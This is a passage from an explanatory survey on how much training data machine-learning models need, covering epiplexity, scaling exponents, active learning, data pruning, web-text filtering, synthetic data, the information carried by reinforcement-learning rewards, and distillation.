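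However, these comparisons are per token, and a token can be a whole word in a text but only one pixel in an image. Finzi and colleagues also used published scaling laws to estimate the structure in a trillion tokens. The estimate for images was significantly higher when each token stood for a patch of an image instead of a single pixel. Video had less estimated structure than still images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames are so similar. The ranking therefore depends on how developers divide the data into tokens as well as on the data's content.

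Even the order of the same data can matter. The record of a chess game can list the moves before the final position or after it. Shannon entropy is the same either way, but predicting the position from the moves only requires applying the rules, while predicting the moves from the position requires working out how the pieces got there.

Finzi and colleagues trained models on both versions. With enough computation, the position-first version had higher loss and higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning on two new tasks, models trained on the position-first version were much better at judging how far ahead one side was, but the two groups were equally accurate at finding the best move in puzzles. A developer who compared only the losses would have chosen the other version, even though models trained on it were worse at judging positions.

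The puzzle result also illustrates Finzi and colleagues' warning that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, regardless of what the structure is about. Epiplexity could therefore help people choose training data before they know the tasks, but it does not measure how well the data suit a particular task. For example, a large collection of chess games would do little to help a hospital train a model to read heart recordings, however much structure the games contain.

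### Intrinsic dimension

Epiplexity measures how much there is to learn. How fast the loss falls depends on the data exponent. An older theory, proposed by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan in 2020, derives this exponent from the data's intrinsic dimension, d, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. A small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, but if every photograph shows the same cup on a turntable, the angle alone is enough to tell them apart. The photographs then lie along a curve in a space with 3,072 dimensions, so d is one.

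Dimension matters because a learner relies on nearby examples. One that has seen a cup at angles of 40 and 50 degrees can make a good guess about 45. Halving the gaps between examples takes twice as many examples along a curve, four times as many on a surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (Miñoza, Legara and Monterola, 2026) derives an error that falls as n^(−1/(d+2)) for n examples. By this formula, halving the error takes 8 times the data when d is 1 and 4,096 times when d is 10. Halving it would be impossible if d were 3,072, so low intrinsic dimension is a plausible reason why networks can learn from images at all.

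The theory has serious problems as a way to predict how much data a system needs. The formula of Miñoza and colleagues describes the hardest learning problems of a given dimension, and real ones can be much easier. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.366 would imply that text has an intrinsic dimension of 0.7, which makes no sense. The dimension also describes only the inputs, but the amount of data needed depends on the rule being learned as well. In the symptoms example, about 500 patients were enough to learn a conjunction, but learning an arbitrary rule for the same patients took millions.

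A property of the data alone cannot explain why different architectures had exponents between 0.31 and 0.75 on the same molecules. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that the exponent can depend on how developers prepare the data and on whether the network learns its own features during training. Text poses a further difficulty because sentences have no obvious distance between them.

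### Predicting the exponent from the statistics of text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent from two properties of a text that they can measure without a learning curve. Their method does not use distances between sentences.

The first is how fast context reduces uncertainty. After the single word "the", almost any noun could follow. After a whole paragraph about a dog and its lost ball, few words are likely. If H(n) is the entropy of the next token when the previous n tokens are known, and H(∞) the uncertainty that no amount of context removes, the theory assumes that

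H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^(−γ)

Cagnetta and colleagues estimated H(n) from the losses of trained language models, because counting cannot measure H(n) when most long passages occur only once. A model's loss on tokens with exactly n tokens of context cannot be lower than H(n), and it approaches H(n) as the training data grow. Several architectures gave nearly the same γ, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

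The second property is how fast the connection between tokens fades with distance. It is measured by counting how often each pair of tokens occurs n positions apart and subtracting the number expected by chance. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, this gives a table of 67 million entries for each distance. The strongest pattern in the table weakens with distance as n^(−κ).

A learner has to detect these connections in a limited sample. With U unique tokens, random fluctuations in the table have a size of about 1/√U, so a connection is visible only if n^(−κ) is larger than that. The greatest distance at which the model can use context is therefore

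n* ∝ U^(1/(2κ))

If the model quickly learns to make good use of all context within this distance, its remaining loss comes mainly from what lies beyond it. Putting n* into the formula for uncertainty gives

L − H(∞) ∝ U^(−γ/(2κ))

The predicted data exponent is γ/(2κ). Cagnetta and colleagues tested this prediction on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, γ was 0.325 and κ was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Doubling the usable context then requires 3.4 times as much data (2^1.76) and lowers the reducible loss by 20%.

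| Text | γ | κ | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent (95% interval) | Predicted growth in data that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 0.173–0.185 | about 40 times |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 0.147–0.161 | about 140 times |

The measured exponents come from the eight smallest dataset sizes for each text. With twelve sizes, the interval for TinyStories falls to 0.149–0.175. Some decline is expected, because at larger sizes the usable context approaches the longest passage the models can process.

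The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths n should all coincide after multiplying the loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2κ). The curves coincided closely on both texts. One exception was a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves coincided best with κ at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88.

WikiText is a weaker test than the table suggests. The connections between words fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so Cagnetta and colleagues used only the shorter distances and estimated γ from three points. Within the stated uncertainty, the predicted exponent could range from 0.116 to 0.166, so halving the reducible loss could take 65 to 390 times as much data.

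A more general concern is that they fitted both γ and the learning curves without a floor, which Barkeshli and colleagues had warned about. The predicted and measured exponents could then agree because both are too low.

### What nobody has tested at frontier scale

With the largest datasets in these experiments, the models could use a few tens of tokens of context, about a few sentences. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at a time. If the TinyStories values held throughout, extending the usable context from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much data. In WikiText, however, the slope changes at 32 tokens, which is a reason to doubt such extrapolations. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether their theory applies at that scale.

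Liu and Gore argue that the exponent is about 1/3 for any text. They accept that values between 0.14 and 0.19 fit the early part of training, but think the loss falls more steeply once the model makes confident predictions. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) also reports exponents close to 1/3 for language models. With an exponent of 1/3, halving the reducible loss takes 8 times as much data, compared with 40 or 140 times in the table.

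The two theories may partly describe different limits. Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited only by the number of unique tokens. Liu and Gore argue that loss depends on the number of training steps, and that it follows the amount of data only because each step in a single pass uses new tokens. If so, a developer with a large and varied dataset could keep lowering the loss by training longer on the same text. The experiments with repeated data only partly support this, since even the best-regularised models eventually stopped improving with more passes.

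The direct comparison of epiplexity in text, chess and images used models of up to 160 million parameters. The figures for a trillion tokens come from fitted learning curves, so an error in the curves' parameter β would affect the estimate of how much structure a large dataset contains.

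## Choosing and making more informative examples

Epiplexity describes how much a model can learn from an existing dataset. Developers can also choose or write examples so that a model learns more from each one. In the best case, the model then needs two examples instead of thousands.

### Finding a cut-off with random tests, chosen tests and a teacher

Suppose an engineer wants to find the pressure at which a type of seal starts to leak, to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each test shows whether a new seal holds or leaks at one pressure.

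If the pressures are random, the learner can estimate the cut-off as the lowest pressure at which a seal leaked. This estimate is off by more than 0.001 only if no test fell within the 0.001 just above the true cut-off. With n tests, the probability of that is (1 − 0.001)^n, which is at most e^(−0.001n). Setting this bound to 0.05 gives n = ln 20 / 0.001, or about 3,000 tests.

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. To find a cut-off pressure between 0 and 1, it tests 0.5 first, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result. Each test halves the range that can contain the cut-off, so ten tests narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original width.

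*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) adds a teacher who already knows the cut-off. The teacher shows the learner two pressures less than 0.001 apart, one just below the cut-off and one just above, so any cut-off that fits both examples is close enough. The teaching dimension of a list of rules is the smallest number of examples a teacher needs to convey any rule on the list, and here it is two. Making the result ten times more precise takes 30,000 random tests or three to four more chosen ones, but the teacher still needs two examples. Teachers are useful when they know the answers but can't write down the rule, like a person who recognises cats.

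Active learning does not help with every rule. If seals leaked only within a band of pressures 0.001 wide, a seal that held would not show whether the band was above or below the tested pressure. The learner could not halve the range and might need about a thousand tests to find the first leak.

### When label noise removes the gain

A single wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half of the range. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the learner can ask each of its ten questions seven times and use the majority answer. The chance that any of the ten majority answers is wrong is then below 3%. This takes 70 tests, still far fewer than 3,000.

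Repeating questions works much less well if the answers get less reliable near the cut-off. This is common in practice, because annotators agree on clear cases and disagree on borderline ones, which active learning tends to select. Where answers are right only 51% of the time, the learner needs about 6,800 of them to be 95% sure that the majority answer is right.

According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), active learning keeps its exponential advantage if the probability of a wrong label stays clearly below one half for every input. If that probability can approach one half near the boundary, the number of questions generally grows as a power of 1/ε rather than as its logarithm, where ε is the permitted error. *Activized Learning* (2011) cites a proof by Kääriäinen that guarantees based only on the overall share of wrong labels can improve on random sampling by at most a constant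 factor.

One remedy is to let the system abstain on borderline inputs, for example by passing an unclear scan to a doctor. If abstaining is penalized slightly less than guessing, the exponential advantage returns even with noisy labels. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives a method for choosing questions that works with noisy labels and needs at most roughly ln|H| times as many questions as the best possible method, where |H| is the number of candidate rules.

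### Why most examples in a large dataset add little

Developers often already have a large dataset and want to know which parts to keep. Discarding the rest is called data pruning. The seal example shows why pruning can work. After n random tests, the gap between the highest pressure that held and the lowest that leaked is about 2/n wide on average. The learner gains information only from a test inside this gap. After 1,000 tests, only about one new test in 500 falls inside it. Of 3,000 random tests, only about 16 ever narrow the gap.

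Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, extended this idea to inputs with many dimensions. In their theory, an example's label depends on which side of a flat boundary it lies on, and examples closer to the boundary are harder. With random data, each new example adds less information than the one before, so the error falls only as a power law. If a developer keeps only hard examples, each one can add the same amount of information, and the error can fall exponentially with the number kept. However, the share kept has to shrink as the original dataset grows. Always keeping the hardest 20%, for instance, eventually gives the same power-law exponent as random data.

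When data are scarce, keeping the easy examples works better. A learner with few examples does not yet know roughly where the boundary between classes runs. It can learn this from easy examples, but the labels of hard ones depend on small differences that it cannot yet interpret. Once the learner knows the boundary's rough position, only hard examples can refine it. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch from easy to hard examples when they trained an image network on different amounts of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

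Pruning also needs an accurate ranking of difficulty. Nobody knows the true boundary in advance, so developers typically estimate difficulty with a briefly trained model. In the theory, if that model's boundary is tilted by 10 degrees from the true one, pruning a very large dataset to less than 24% of its original size brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

The savings on real images were smaller than the theory allows. On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the best methods could discard about 20% of the images without reducing accuracy, and most other methods could not. ImageNet's creators had already removed many uninformative pictures, which may have left less to prune. Pretraining allowed much more pruning. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger image collection did as well when fine-tuned on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10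 as when fine-tuned on all of it.

### How label quality changes what to keep

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extended the theory to data with unreliable labels. They compared large and small datasets with good and poor labels, and found that keeping only the hard examples beat using all the data only when the dataset was large and the labels were good.

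They also tested this on ImageNet, using a model to label the images and choose which to keep. Keeping easy examples worked better when they had trained this model on 160,000 images. With 1.2 million training images, its labels were more accurate and keeping hard examples worked better.

Dohmatob and colleagues also use their theory to explain why training on 1,000 selected problems seemed to give better results on the AIME mathematics exam than training on the full pool of 59,000 in the *s1* experiments. But the selected problems gave better results only when the model also reasoned for longer. The result is good evidence that most of the pool was redundant, but not that training on the other 58,000 problems made the model worse.

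More data helped on the hardest AIME questions. In results that Dohmatob and colleagues cite, the score rose from 28.4% with 1,000 training examples to 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. The source of the data also mattered, since the score was only 47.9% with 114,000 examples from a different collection.

In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) proves how much pruning can help in a simple case. A linear model with N parameters trains on P examples, where P is much larger than N, to minimize the squared difference between prediction and label. With all the data, the error rate falls in proportion to √(N/P). With the best selection, which keeps about 2N hard examples, it falls to about 0.23·N/P. For 40 parameters and 4,000 examples, the predicted error rate is 2.4% with all the data and 0.23% with the best 80 examples. Reaching 0.23% without pruning would take about 436,000 examples.

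This saving has two limits. First, squared loss is a poor choice for yes/no questions because it penalises a model for being too confident even when it is right, so easy examples pull the boundary out of place. The learner that Sorscher and colleagues studied already had an error proportional to 1/P with random data, so pruning partly repairs a weakness of the training method. Second, the proof assumes a perfect ranking of difficulty, which only someone who knows the true boundary could provide.

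### Removing 99% of the data from materials simulations

A study by Michigan Technological University, UCLA and Johns Hopkins University received press coverage in November 2026 because its models still worked when 99% of their training data was removed. In *Surprisingly High Redundancy in Electronic Structure Data Across Materials*, Hossain, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict electron density at points on a fine grid from the positions of nearby atoms. They studied aluminium, water, an alloy of silicon, germanium and tin, and an alloy of chromium, iron, cobalt and nickel. Łysoń (2026), in the Polish press report *Zabrali modelom AI aż 99% danych. Nie uwierzysz, co stało się później*, puts the training data at about 174 million grid points.

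Hossain and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which points to keep. The best, coverage-centric selection, leaves out a small share of the hardest points, divides the rest into difficulty bands and takes the same number from each band where possible.

| Points kept | Share removable before the density error clearly rises |
|---|---|
| The hardest | up to 40–60% |
| A random selection | up to 40–80% |
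| Equal numbers from each band of difficulty | up to 80–90% |

When the coverage method removed 99% of the points, leaving 1%, the error rose. Energies calculated from the predicted densities were still within one kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard of accuracy in chemistry, for every material except the chromium alloy. Models trained on 10% of the points did as well as the originals on new cases such as missing atoms, larger systems and higher temperatures. With 1%, the energy error for the chromium alloy again exceeded one kilocalorie per mole.

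Keeping only the hardest points failed even though data were plentiful. The pruning theory for yes/no labels does not directly apply, because this task is to predict a number at every point in space. A model trained only near atomic cores, where density changes fast, has little basis for predictions in the regions between atoms, where it changes more slowly. In Dohmatob's theory, too, using all the data is best for predicting numbers when the labels have no systematic error.

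Hossain and colleagues attribute the redundancy to the data's low intrinsic dimension. Each point has 236 or 295 input numbers, but most estimates of the intrinsic dimension were between 65 and 90. They do not claim a formula that links dimension to how much data one can remove.

One simulation produces the electron density at all its grid points together, and Hossain and colleagues removed individual points after running every simulation. Removing them cut training time by a factor of three to six, but the study does not show that materials scientists need 99% fewer simulations.

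Researchers can reduce the computation needed for simulations by choosing beforehand which arrangements of atoms to simulate. A group at MIT led by Rodrigo Freitas designs training sets to contain a wider variety of small groups of atoms. The usual approach often takes more than 100,000 hours of computation for one material, according to Technology Networks' *A Better Way to Model the Behavior of Metal Alloys*. Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest using fast, approximate calculations to decide which structures to calculate with a more computationally demanding method.

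### Filtering web text

Developers choose which web pages to keep by removing copies and looking for signs of quality. How hard a page is to predict is a poor guide, because noise is the hardest text to predict.

Datasets contain more copies than simple checks reveal. A 2024 article in Communications of the ACM describes a widely used dataset in which one 60-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times. Models trained after researchers removed near-copies reproduced memorised text a tenth as often. In an experiment at Anthropic, repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up about a tenth of the training text, reduced a model's performance to that of a model half its size.

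The DataComp project compares filters fairly by training the same model in the same way on each filtered dataset. Researchers can then measure how many tokens of each dataset the model needs to reach the same score. FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 collection of web pages that a classifier rated as educational, matched two older web collections on a test of school and university subjects with about a tenth of the tokens, according to its developers. This reduction applies to that kind of test, for which educational pages are especially useful.

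Microsoft's 2023 phi models took selection further. Phi-1, a Python programming model, trained on a dataset of only 7 billion tokens, including textbook-style passages written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It was compared with several models ten times its size and beat all but one of them. Its successor, phi-2, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 200 times as many.

Strict filtering becomes a disadvantage when the remaining text is too small for the training budget. Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens, and a filter keeps the best 100 billion, each worth three average tokens. The earlier formula for repeated data, with R* at 15, gives the value of each option in average, unrepeated tokens:

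| Tokens processed in training | Filtered text | All text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 300 billion (1 pass) | 100 billion (a tenth of a pass) |
| 1 trillion | 2.3 trillion (10 passes) | 1 trillion (1 pass) |
| 5 trillion | 4.6 trillion (50 passes) | 4.5 trillion (5 passes) |
| 10 trillion | 4.8 trillion (100 passes) | 7.8 trillion (10 passes) |

The filter triples the value of a small training run but makes a very large one worse. In practice, the advantage would probably disappear sooner, because this formula leaves out overfitting. Under the simplest penalty that Lovelace and colleagues fitted, overfitting at 5 trillion tokens would add about 120 times as much loss with the filtered text as with the unfiltered text. The best filter therefore becomes less strict as the training budget grows. Moderate filtering can still be worth some repetition. In experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and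 colleagues, two passes over filtered text beat one pass over all of the text.

### Writing new text from old

A developer who has run out of good text can have a model write more text that presents the same facts and connections in forms easier to learn from.

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes two methods of generating training text. The first, EntiGraph, expands a small specialised collection of documents into a larger and more varied one, so that a pretrained model can absorb its contents through further training. The second, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, is for training a model from scratch on limited text. It finds pairs of related documents in the collection, such as two articles about the same event, and trains a model to write one document of each pair from the other. This model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and the final model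 trains on the old and new text together.

In the 2025 experiments on this method, the synthetic text gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have given with the same computation. The method uses no outside model trained on other data, so it reduces the total data needed, whereas phi-1 relied partly on the data used to train GPT-3.5. However, the comparison was with a model trained repeatedly on the original text, and better regularisation of that model might reduce the advantage.

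### When training on model output makes a model worse

Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of a text. A model learns the word frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 words. A second model then learns from this sample. The probability that the sample doesn't contain the word is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the word is missing and the second model only copies the frequencies it finds, no later model in the chain will use the word. Each generation can lose more rare words this way, which is one form of what researchers call model collapse. Keeping the original text in every generation's training data prevents this permanent loss.

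Models also pass on systematic errors. If a model mislabels 20% of images in a consistent way, another model that learns from its labels will tend to mislabel the same 20%, however many images it is trained on. Errors can also build up over generations. Communications of the ACM reports that image generators at Rice University began to draw faces with crosshatch patterns when trained on the output of earlier ones. Developers can run into the same problem unintentionally when they train models on web text, which now includes a lot of model output.

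Selecting examples can prevent much of this damage if the selection adds information that the generating model lacks. Dohmatob and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image model on its own labels. Its accuracy fell from round to round when they used all the labels, but held steady when they kept only hard examples with valid labels. In programming and mathematics, a compiler or an answer key can check which examples are valid.

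Dohmatob's theory gives a similar result for predicting numbers. Systematic errors in the labels cause a prediction error that more data can't remove. Selecting examples can lower this error, but the theory assumes that the judge selecting them knows the right answers, and even then the improvement grows extremely slowly with the amount of data.

### What curation costs

Choosing examples well can take more computation than it saves. One of the best methods for scoring ImageNet images measures how much training on an image changes a model's chance of labelling it correctly, which requires training many models with and without that image. Sorscher and colleagues developed a method that needs less computation. It groups images by how a pretrained model represents them and treats those far from the centre of their group as hard. It needs no labels, and it matched the best method until they had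 removed 20–30% of the images. They suggest that developers share selected datasets, since the computation spent on selection is easier to justify if many models use the result.

Human judgement is harder to share across languages and subjects. Researchers from 20 universities examined 205 web-crawled datasets in languages other than English, according to Communications of the ACM. They found 15 unusable, and in almost 90 others fewer than half the sentences were suitable. Checking such datasets requires people who can read each language, and a strict filter may leave too little text to train on. Active learning needs fewer labels, but it uses earlier labels to choose which examples to label next, so experts have to be available throughout instead of labelling everything at once.

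Curation can also make a dataset narrower. All the scoring methods that Sorscher and colleagues tested on ImageNet increased the imbalance between classes, and performance suffered until the researchers required a more even selection. A filter for educational pages can remove much of the everyday conversation that a chatbot needs.

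## How much a label, a score, a teacher or a simulator tells the learner

Ten well-chosen tests were enough to find the pressure at which a seal leaks because each was equally likely to show a leak or no leak, so each result carried a full bit of information. The results of random tests soon became predictable and carried almost none. The same measure applies to any kind of feedback. A photograph can come with a yes/no answer, the name of one of 1,000 classes, or a probability for every class, and the number of photographs a model needs depends on which of these it gets.

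### The most that a label or a score can carry

A yes/no label carries at most 1 bit, and a label that picks out one of 1,000 equally likely classes carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. These figures apply to a model that starts by giving every answer the same probability. If the model already gives the right class a probability of 90%, the label adds only about 0.15 bits.

The next token in a text also carries less information as the model learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that it carries at most about 16 bits at the start of pretraining, about 11 once the model knows how common each token is, and about 3 for most of training.

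In reinforcement learning, the feedback is often a single pass or fail for a whole attempt. If the model passes with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = p·log₂(1/p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits. This is 1 bit when the model passes half the time and 0.08 when it passes 1% of the time. A rare pass is very informative, at 6.6 bits, but it comes with 99 failures that the model could have predicted.

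A learner trying to identify a number between 1 and 1,000 needs only one example if it is told the number. If it hears only "right" or "wrong", it needs about 500 guesses on average, because each "wrong" rules out only one number. If it hears "higher" or "lower", ten guesses are enough. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs on a similar task, in which models needed far more examples with right/wrong feedback than with the full answer.

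### Why reinforcement learning needs so many attempts

Language models usually learn from scores by a method called policy gradient, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem. Training changes the parameters in proportion to

(r − r̄)·∇ ln p(attempt)

where r is the attempt's score, r̄ is the group's average score, and ∇ ln p(attempt) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that attempt more likely. Only the scores contain information about what counts as a right answer. The model could compute everything else without any feedback.

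*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that an attempt at a problem carries about one bit at most, however many tokens it contains. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which gives at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts, or at most about 5.3 million bits. Fewer than 2 million tokens of ordinary text carry as much, at 3 bits per token.

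The model gets even less information when a problem is too hard or too easy. If all attempts in a group get the same score, r − r̄ is zero and the parameters do not change. The table assumes groups of 16, the size used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

| Share of attempts that pass | Most bits per attempt | Average attempts until the first pass | Chance that a group of 16 has both passes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
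| 50% | 1 | 2 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 0% | 0 | none ever passes | 0% |

Reinforcement learning stalls on tasks the model never solves (the last row) because every attempt gets the same score, so more attempts don't help. But a worked answer is most informative when the model would never have found it. Developers therefore train the model on examples first, until it passes at least occasionally. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on how much data AI systems use, each skill needs at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and scoring rules, and the model then makes hundreds to thousands of attempts per task.

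Developers can also choose problems of medium difficulty and replace them with harder ones as the model improves. At a pass rate of 99%, the result of an attempt provides as little information on average as at 1%, so it takes many attempts to turn a model that usually succeeds into one that nearly always does.

Grading each step of an attempt gives the learner more information than grading only the final result. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 63% of the time, it completes the whole task in about 1% of attempts, so a single pass-or-fail grade carries about 0.08 bits on average. Checking each step in turn until the first mistake raises that to about 2.5 bits, roughly 30 times as much. This requires someone who can grade the steps reliably. A finer scoring scale does not necessarily help. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a score stored as a 32-bit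 number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

A model can make thousands of attempts at the same problem using only computation, which is why training on a single problem can work. How much a model can learn from a few problems varies between models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares Qwen and Llama models trained on 8 to 2,048 randomly chosen problems. With only 8, some models stopped improving on their training problems within 100 steps, while others kept learning for longer.

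### Few bits, but the relevant ones

Reinforcement learning often brings large improvements within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, even though by this count it gives the model very little information per token. When an attempt takes more than 10,000 tokens, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, compared with about 3 in pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, it gets less than a millionth of a bit per token.

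*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that counting bits leaves out what the bits are about. Most of the information in a worked solution concerns its wording, and training on it pushes the model to reproduce that wording. A pass or fail concerns only whether the attempt succeeded. On this view, reinforcement learning works when a few relevant bits are enough to turn the pretrained model into a good one. Reinforcement learning can't teach a language from scratch, because that takes a very large number of bits.

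Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested a related idea in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), that a model should be able to store what it learns in a very small change if the score carries little information and nearly all of it is relevant. They kept the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fixed and added corrections built from fixed random patterns, so training only adjusted how strongly each pattern was applied.

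Reinforcement learning that trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions gave 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning gave 95% and worked solutions gave 84%. The reinforcement learning run used about 90,000 attempts, so the model stored only a tiny fraction of the small amount of information in the rewards.

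Part of the improvement from 76% may come from presenting answers in the expected form rather than from better mathematics, since the same model scored 88% on GSM8K before any training in another set-up. On five harder tests, training 13 numbers still raised the average from 30.7% to 41.7%, compared with 47.9% for training all 7.6 billion parameters. Qwen models needed smaller changes than Llama models, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have trained on similar problems before. The results fit earlier evidence that reinforcement learning on small datasets mostly draws out abilities a model already has.

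The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative accepts that some bits are worth much more than others. It suggests that the shortage of bits in reinforcement learning limits the breadth of what a model learns. Pretraining teaches a model about thousands of subjects that nobody planned for, while reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on the tasks that developers chose. This is a hypothesis, and the gains are not always confined to the chosen tasks. Training on one mathematics problem has also improved answers in physics, chemistry and biology.

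### Distillation, or learning from a full set of probabilities

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, can provide much more information per example than labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a photograph of a BMW. The label is just "BMW", but a trained model also gives a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". These probabilities for wrong answers show which things resemble each other, and the student learns this from every photograph.

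The probabilities are often too small to affect training, so Hinton and colleagues flatten them with a number T, called the temperature:

q_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the teacher's raw score for class i, and q_i is the probability the student should match. If the raw scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 3 and −2, then at T = 1 the truck gets a probability of 0.09% and the carrot 0.0006%. At T = 5, they get 18% and 7%, which is enough for the student to learn from.

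Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, which came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The student could therefore learn about 3s only from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. After they corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

In speech recognition, distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's probabilities, greatly reduced the data the student needed. A model trained on 2,000 hours of speech with ordinary labels classified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly. With 3% of that data, a model reached 44.5% using ordinary labels and 57.0% using the teacher's probabilities. The total data needed did not fall, because the teacher had learned from the full dataset.

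Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how this works for language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The student's loss follows

L_S = L_T + m·(A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N the student's number of parameters and D the number of tokens used for distillation. The constants differ from those in the Chinchilla law. The factor m depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text.

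The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, L_T. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but m rises, because a stronger teacher is harder for the student to imitate. Beyond a certain point the second effect outweighs the first, and a better teacher produces a worse student. The formula predicted students' losses to within about 1%, although a few students outperformed their teachers, which the formula does not allow.

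Distillation helps most when the student has a modest number of tokens. With enough tokens or computation, ordinary training always matches distillation, though larger students need more before it does. Busbridge and colleagues also found that a developer who would have to train a teacher for just one student gets a better model by training the student directly. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or will serve several purposes.

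### A teacher that grades the student's own attempts

A student trained only on its teacher's answers never learns to recover from its own mistakes, because an error the teacher would not have made puts it in a situation its training didn't cover. Further errors follow. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the attempts and the teacher grade every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, another post from 2025, compares this to a chess coach who judges each of a pupil's moves. In the same analogy, a pupil learning by reinforcement learning is told only who won, and one learning by ordinary distillation watches a grandmaster play.

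The grade for each token is

ln p_teacher − ln p_student

If both models give the token a probability of 50%, the grade is zero. If the student gives it 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the grade is −3.9. The teacher only has to process the attempt, which takes much less computation than generating one.

In one example, the student had to work out how many whole ice cubes were left in a frying pan. It treated the problem as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the phrases where the reasoning went wrong but barely penalised the final answer, since that followed from what came before. A pass-or-fail grade would have penalised every token equally.

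To measure the gain, the company first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which took 70 steps. It then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. In another test, the copy trained on a single problem, writing 5,120 attempts for the teacher to grade, and came close to the teacher's score on the AIME mathematics exam.

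The developers of Qwen had reported a similar saving. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on the AIME from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of chip time. On-policy distillation raised the same model's score to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Thinking Machines results as independent confirmation.

In the copying experiment, however, the teacher had found its methods through the 70 steps of reinforcement learning, and the 50- to 100-fold saving does not count that search. Distillation can replace the search only when someone has already done it. Thinking Machines Lab compares the search to making a scientific discovery and distillation to teaching it, which is much easier.

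The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) combines the stages to obtain guarantees about how well a model will do on new cases. These guarantees require a very small change to the original model, but Bridgewater found that reinforcement learning often works poorly when it can adjust only a few parameters, because the scores are too sparse. Its method therefore trains a teacher without that restriction and then distils the result into an update of a few kilobytes.

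### Learned simulators

An agent that learns a game by playing it sees what happens after each action, as well as its score. Policy gradient uses this extra information only indirectly, but the agent can also use it to train a world model, a network that predicts the next situation and reward from the current situation and action. Every frame then provides feedback, even if the agent scores nothing. The agent can also practise inside the world model, using a few real interactions to generate many simulated ones.

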